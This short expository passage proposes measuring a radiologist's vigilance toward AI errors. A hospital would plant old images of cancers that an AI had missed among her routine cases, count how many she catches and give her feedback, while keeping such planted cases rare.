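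Test cases with known AI errors could measure vigilance much faster than waiting for real failures. A hospital could mix old images of confirmed cancers that the AI had missed into a radiologist's normal work and count how many she found. With 100 such images, it could estimate her detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. The radiologist in the earlier example would take a century to see that many in practice. The hospital could also tell her right away whether she had missed a cancer, and the pooled experiments tentatively suggest that such feedback helps people learn when to trust an AI. But it would have to keep the number of planted errors low, because a radiologist who saw them every day might start to distrust the AI when it was right.
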